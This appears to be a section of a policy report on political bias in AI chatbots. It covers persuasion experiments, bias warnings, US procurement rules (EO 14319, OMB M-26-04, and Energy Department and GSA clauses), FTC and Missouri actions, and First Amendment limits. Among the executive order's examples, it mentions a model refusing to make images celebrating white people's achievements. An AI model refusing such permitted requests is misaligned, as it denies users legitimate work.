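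A partisan chatbot might reduce hostility if it exposed people to the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) both report improvements after brief conversations with chatbots. In the second study, GPT-4.1 took on a party identity and a position on an issue, sometimes in combinations that defied stereotypes. But researchers assigned those conversations, and people might never choose to have them. People can also react against a chatbot's values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 514 participants used chatbots that gave the same facts with different moral emphases, such as pacifism or fiscal conservatism, and the researchers observed some backfire.

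Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a conversation. Entrenchment, if it happens, would build up over months of use, and none of the experiments followed people for that long.

### Labels, settings and limits

If a slant does less harm when people know about it, a warning should weaken its effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. A stronger version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

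Without a warning, the chatbot reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, making it 28 per cent less persuasive. The milder warning made it 23 per cent less persuasive. Both warnings had significantly more effect than a general notice that AI systems can be biased. People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

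A label that names a political direction can make people more critical, but the chatbot keeps most of its influence. The chatbot in the study was arguing for the economists' view, so the warning also made people less likely to give up a false belief. The share who completely abandoned their mistaken belief fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. The warning accused the chatbot of favouring the user's political opponents, and a maker's plain statement of its own product's politics might provoke less resistance, especially among users who share those politics.

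Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced just as much as people who did not. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns warnings about bias would provide, because the people who noticed may have been easier or harder to persuade for other reasons.

Disclosure still helps people choose, and it has to cover sources as well as opinions. Truth Search's launch announcement did not mention any restriction on sources, according to Axios. Users could find the pattern by reading the citations, but they would have to compare the answers with Perplexity's to learn what was missing.

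A visible setting that users turn on themselves and can turn off would preserve the main benefit of choice without the secrecy that Timoneda documented. It might also reduce the pressure on companies to build separate models for each side. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. When they told Mistral 7B that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, its answers differed on 19 to 24 per cent of questions. One model could therefore serve both parties, but it would still give them different answers.

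Deciding how far such a setting should reach is harder. Rozado argued in a 2023 report that chatbots should state that vaccines do not cause autism but take no side on abortion or the death penalty. Applied to adjustable models, this distinction would let users choose the values a chatbot argues from, but not the facts it reports. A conservative version could argue against a carbon tax without denying that the planet is warming.

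Choice of sources does not fit neatly on either side of that line, because it seems a matter of taste but also affects accuracy. The right-wing bot in He and colleagues' study correctly labelled 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines, against 88 to 91 per cent for the left-wing one, though both ran on the same model. A company could let users favour certain outlets and still require the chatbot to check factual claims against other sources. It would then have to decide which claims are factual and which checkers to trust, so companies that offer a choice of models still face the judgements that made neutrality so difficult.

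Pooling feedback raises the same problem on a larger scale. It could keep one company's models from diverging, but rival companies would have to cooperate to stop the whole market from splitting. They have commercial reasons to withhold their data and please their existing users. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone would also have to decide whose preferences the shared feedback represents and when to protect a minority's views from the majority's.

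## United States rules against ideological bias in AI

When a federal agency buys a chatbot, someone in government has to decide which claims are factual and what counts as fair treatment of other claims. President Trump gave agencies a first set of instructions in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, and officials have been rewriting them since.

### The order's two principles

The order covers what the government buys. Its text in the Federal Register expresses reluctance to regulate models "in the private marketplace", but claims an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Agencies may buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

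- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

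The order's description of DEI mixes conduct with ideas. It covers suppressing facts about race or sex and manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A model cannot summarise a discrimination lawsuit or a psychology paper on unconscious bias without using such concepts. The order does not distinguish explaining an idea from endorsing it, so a cautious supplier might train a model to avoid both.

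The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, which is clearly a reference to Gemini. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve images, although the order's main requirements apply to language models. Neither of the order's principles fully explains what was wrong with the third answer, because it was a moral judgment, not a factual error, and chatbots are not expected to be neutral about nuclear war.

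The order makes an exception for ideological judgments that the user prompts or that are "readily accessible" to the user. For example, if an official asks a chatbot for a speech in favour of a carbon tax, the chatbot may write one because the user prompted the judgment. If the supplier secretly instructs the chatbot to describe carbon taxes favourably, the supplier breaks the rule. If the supplier publishes that instruction, it could argue that the judgment is now readily accessible, because the order allows suppliers to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. But the chatbot would still not be the neutral tool that the same principle requires, and the order doesn't settle which requirement prevails.

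The word "intentionally" also makes the rule a better fit for Marc Andreessen's claim that the bias is deliberate than for the evidence that some of it is inherited.

### What suppliers must disclose

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Its director issued them on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He restated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

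The memorandum relies mainly on documentation. Agencies must request a minimum set of documents for every language model they buy, and may request more if the planned use calls for it, as with a chatbot that will serve the public.

| Minimum disclosure | Enhanced disclosure |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | System prompts, and training steps that affect factual accuracy |
| Model, system or data cards (summaries of training, risks and test scores) | Types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict |
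| Tutorials or guides for users | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign or state rules |
| | Changes by a reseller, such as extra filters or instructions |

A supplier can meet the minimum requirements without providing any measurement of political lean, because a model card need not include one. The memorandum sets no required score, even under enhanced disclosure. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot favours one party must choose its own test and decide what result is acceptable.

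This light approach has some merit. The enhanced disclosures cover most of the stages at which bias can enter a chatbot, and Vought recognises that the importance of each principle varies by product. Truthfulness is likely to matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for instance. But the minimum documents would do little to reveal a hidden bias.

Agencies should describe the disclosure requirements in their contracts as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a problem. A single slanted answer would not be grounds for termination. If the supplier has had a reasonable period to fix the fault and the agency terminates the contract, the order requires the supplier to pay the cost of removing the model from service.

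The memorandum does not cover national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also does not cover AI that contractors use for their own administration. Agencies need not apply the requirements to models they obtain under free open-source licences, but should check those models against the principles before use. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so if the memorandum lapses, agencies would still have to follow the two principles without the guidance that explains them.

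### How the Energy Department applied the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows how an agency can turn these general principles into contract terms. It took effect immediately for purchases in which AI is a predominant part. It exempts the department's management and operating contracts for now because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

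The department wrote its own definition of neutrality, under which a chatbot's default responses must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The definition is more even-handed than the order because it names no ideology, and it is broader because it also covers unintended bias.

The neutrality requirement is also too broad if officials read it literally. A chatbot that says human activity is the main cause of recent global warming disadvantages the opposing viewpoint. The contract also requires factual accuracy, so a contracting officer would probably accept the answer, but the text doesn't rank accuracy above neutrality. The two duties also have different standards: the contractor must use "reasonably designed processes" to promote accurate output, but must "ensure" neutral default behaviour.

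Contractors must test for ideological bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the department found that a chatbot wrote fuller essays for nuclear power than against it, the contract would allow these steps:

1. The department sends a written notice of non-compliance.
2. The contractor has a set period to submit and carry out a correction plan at its own expense, which might include new instructions and further tests.
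3. If that fails, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend the function, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or pursue termination.

The department does not define how large a difference must be to count as "systematic", so two contracting officers could reach opposite decisions from the same paired-prompt score without either misreading the clause.

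### Three versions of the General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use to buy goods and services, so its terms matter more to suppliers than those of any single department. It has published three versions of an AI clause in 2026.

GSA released the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It required suppliers to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems followed the two principles, and it named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. GSA replaced it on 17 June with a second draft. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) identifies the bias terms as the only area where the June draft was stricter. Suppliers now had to "ensure" compliance,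 rather than make commercial efforts to do so. The draft no longer mentioned diversity programmes, but it listed ways a supplier might introduce partisan judgments, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. GSA issued the third version in late September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with both principles | "Ensure" compliance with both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
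| Ban on partisan judgments | Yes, with diversity programmes as an example of dogma | Yes, without that example | Mostly removed |
| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must reveal benchmarks used to justify a penalty | Kept |
| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | "Reasonable" costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

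The order's ban on partisan judgments had an exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. Neither draft included that exception. A supplier could at least argue that publishing its instructions was enough under the order, but that defence would have been much weaker under the drafts.

Suppliers objected to the June terms in more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major concerns about the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the bias terms in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026). It argued that no language model can guarantee truthful answers because all of them sometimes invent facts, that "neutral, nonpartisan" has no objective test, and that a company that builds a product on somebody else's model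 could have to pay for a slant it cannot correct.

The first objection is plainly right about a duty to "ensure" truthfulness. The second goes a little too far, because researchers do have tests for political slant, although a model can do well on one and badly on another. The third is partly right, because a reseller cannot change a model's pretraining or its human feedback. But it can change the system prompt, and Westwood and colleagues found that an instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that readers saw.

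A supplier that does not know which test the government will use cannot know what to fix. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's analysis of the March draft, adds that the text does not distinguish "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Companies that test their systems for demographic bias, as state laws increasingly require, could find that federal officials treat those tests as ideology. Secrecy has one advantage, because developers who knew the questions in advance could train their models to pass without making them any fairer elsewhere. GSA could have kept the questions secret but published the method and the pass mark, as examiners commonly do.

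The final clause gives suppliers much of what they asked for. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Suppliers must still make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and to acknowledge uncertainty. On a $4 million order, a supplier whose contract GSA ended for cause would owe at most $1 million in removal costs.

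But the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. It can therefore still stop using a model because of its politics, although the clause now gives suppliers little indication of what political behaviour it forbids. Suppliers must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the changes but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

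The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a permanent rule. Formal rulemaking is still to come. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its largest family of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November. Despite the clause's softer wording, the executive order still directs every agency to put both principles into its contracts for language models, and the Energy Department's stricter terms remain in place.

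### Permitted uses and the dispute with Anthropic

GSA wrote its March draft soon after a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the dispute to the Pentagon's reported demand to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

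The dispute had little to do with political lean, because Anthropic's restrictions limited what a customer could do with Claude, whether its answers leaned left or right. The neutrality rules would hardly have applied to the contested uses either, because M-26-04 exempts national security systems, which include intelligence and weapons systems. Trump nevertheless called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social when he told agencies to stop using its products. He was applying the label to the company's policy on military use rather than to slanted answers.

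The two subjects did overlap in the March draft. It would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Those terms would have covered requests for surveillance as well as for a one-sided pamphlet or an insulting limerick about a foreign leader. Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft dropped both terms.

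### Consumer-protection law

Procurement terms bind only companies that want federal business, but consumer-protection law can cover chatbots used by the general public. Officials have begun to treat political slant as a possible form of deception.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On the day OMB issued its memorandum, Trump signed another executive order directing the commission to explain how that ban applies to AI models, including when it overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The commission worries that AI companies secretly distort answers for ideological reasons, a concern Clay Calvert considers speculative.

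To show deception, the FTC traditionally needs a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Evidence that a chatbot leans politically is not enough. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral and secretly told it to favour one party, the case would be fairly strong. If the company published its rules and promised only to aim for balance, the commission would have to find something false in that promise. Precise claims are easier to challenge, such as OpenAI's published estimate of how rarely ChatGPT's responses show political bias, which investigators could check against the company's records. So far, the evidence that chatbots lean politically is stronger than the evidence that companies intended the lean or hid it.

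In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate matter. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that the commission sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas are not evidence that the commission has found or alleged political bias at either company.

Missouri's inquiry of July 2025 used state consumer law in a similar way. Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after several chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. Facts alone cannot establish a single correct ranking, because the order depends on which words and policies one counts and how heavily one weighs them. Such a ranking may still be badly argued,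 and a chatbot that presents it as plain fact deserves criticism. A few answers to one question are also weak evidence of whether a company had instructed its model to disfavour Trump.

### Free speech and the rights of a buyer

Opponents of these measures argue that the state is imposing its own ideology while claiming to remove one. The wording of the executive order supports their argument. It describes DEI as among the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no right-wing counterpart, so a model that put conservative dogma into its answers would break the rule but would not match any of its examples.

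The Supreme Court has been hostile to governments that try to correct the balance of private speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws on social-media moderation, the majority wrote that it was no job for government to "un-bias" what it thinks biased. A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably fail if chatbots' answers have the same protection as a platform's choice of posts, but courts have not settled whether they do. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbots' output was speech.

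The administration can reply that the government is a customer here. Few people think an agency must buy a history textbook it considers slanted, and a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions on an agency's website in a sense speaks for the agency. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family-planning services and bar staff from counselling patients about abortion within the funded programme.

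The Court set one limit on that reply in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups receiving federal funds for fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it also controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme.

Which of these two cases a chatbot rule resembles depends largely on the stage of production it affects. A supplier can write a special system prompt for federal users without changing what anyone else sees, so a rule about that prompt resembles the condition in *Rust*. But a company is unlikely to train a second large model for one customer, so a rule about training data or human feedback could change the answers that millions of private users receive. The executive order covers how models are "developed", and GSA's June draft explicitly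 mentioned the selection of training data, so both come closer to the condition that the Court rejected in 2013. GSA's final clause still mentions training, but only in connection with factual accuracy.

A government buyer also cannot use a contract to punish opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a rubbish haulier who said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. An agency may drop a chatbot because it answers badly, but dropping one because the company's executives had criticised the president would be much harder to defend. Vague contract terms make it hard to tell which reason an agency acted on. If officials can suspend a model over "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the term, a supplier may find it safest to train the model to please whoever is in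 office.

The buyer's argument is strongest for the disclosure rules in M-26-04, which let an agency learn what it is buying without dictating the model's answers, and for contract terms that apply only to the version the government uses. It is weaker for the order's one-sided account of ideology. It does not apply to the FTC or Missouri, because neither is buying anything. They have to show that a company misled its customers, and an official's dislike of a chatbot's politics is not enough to show that.
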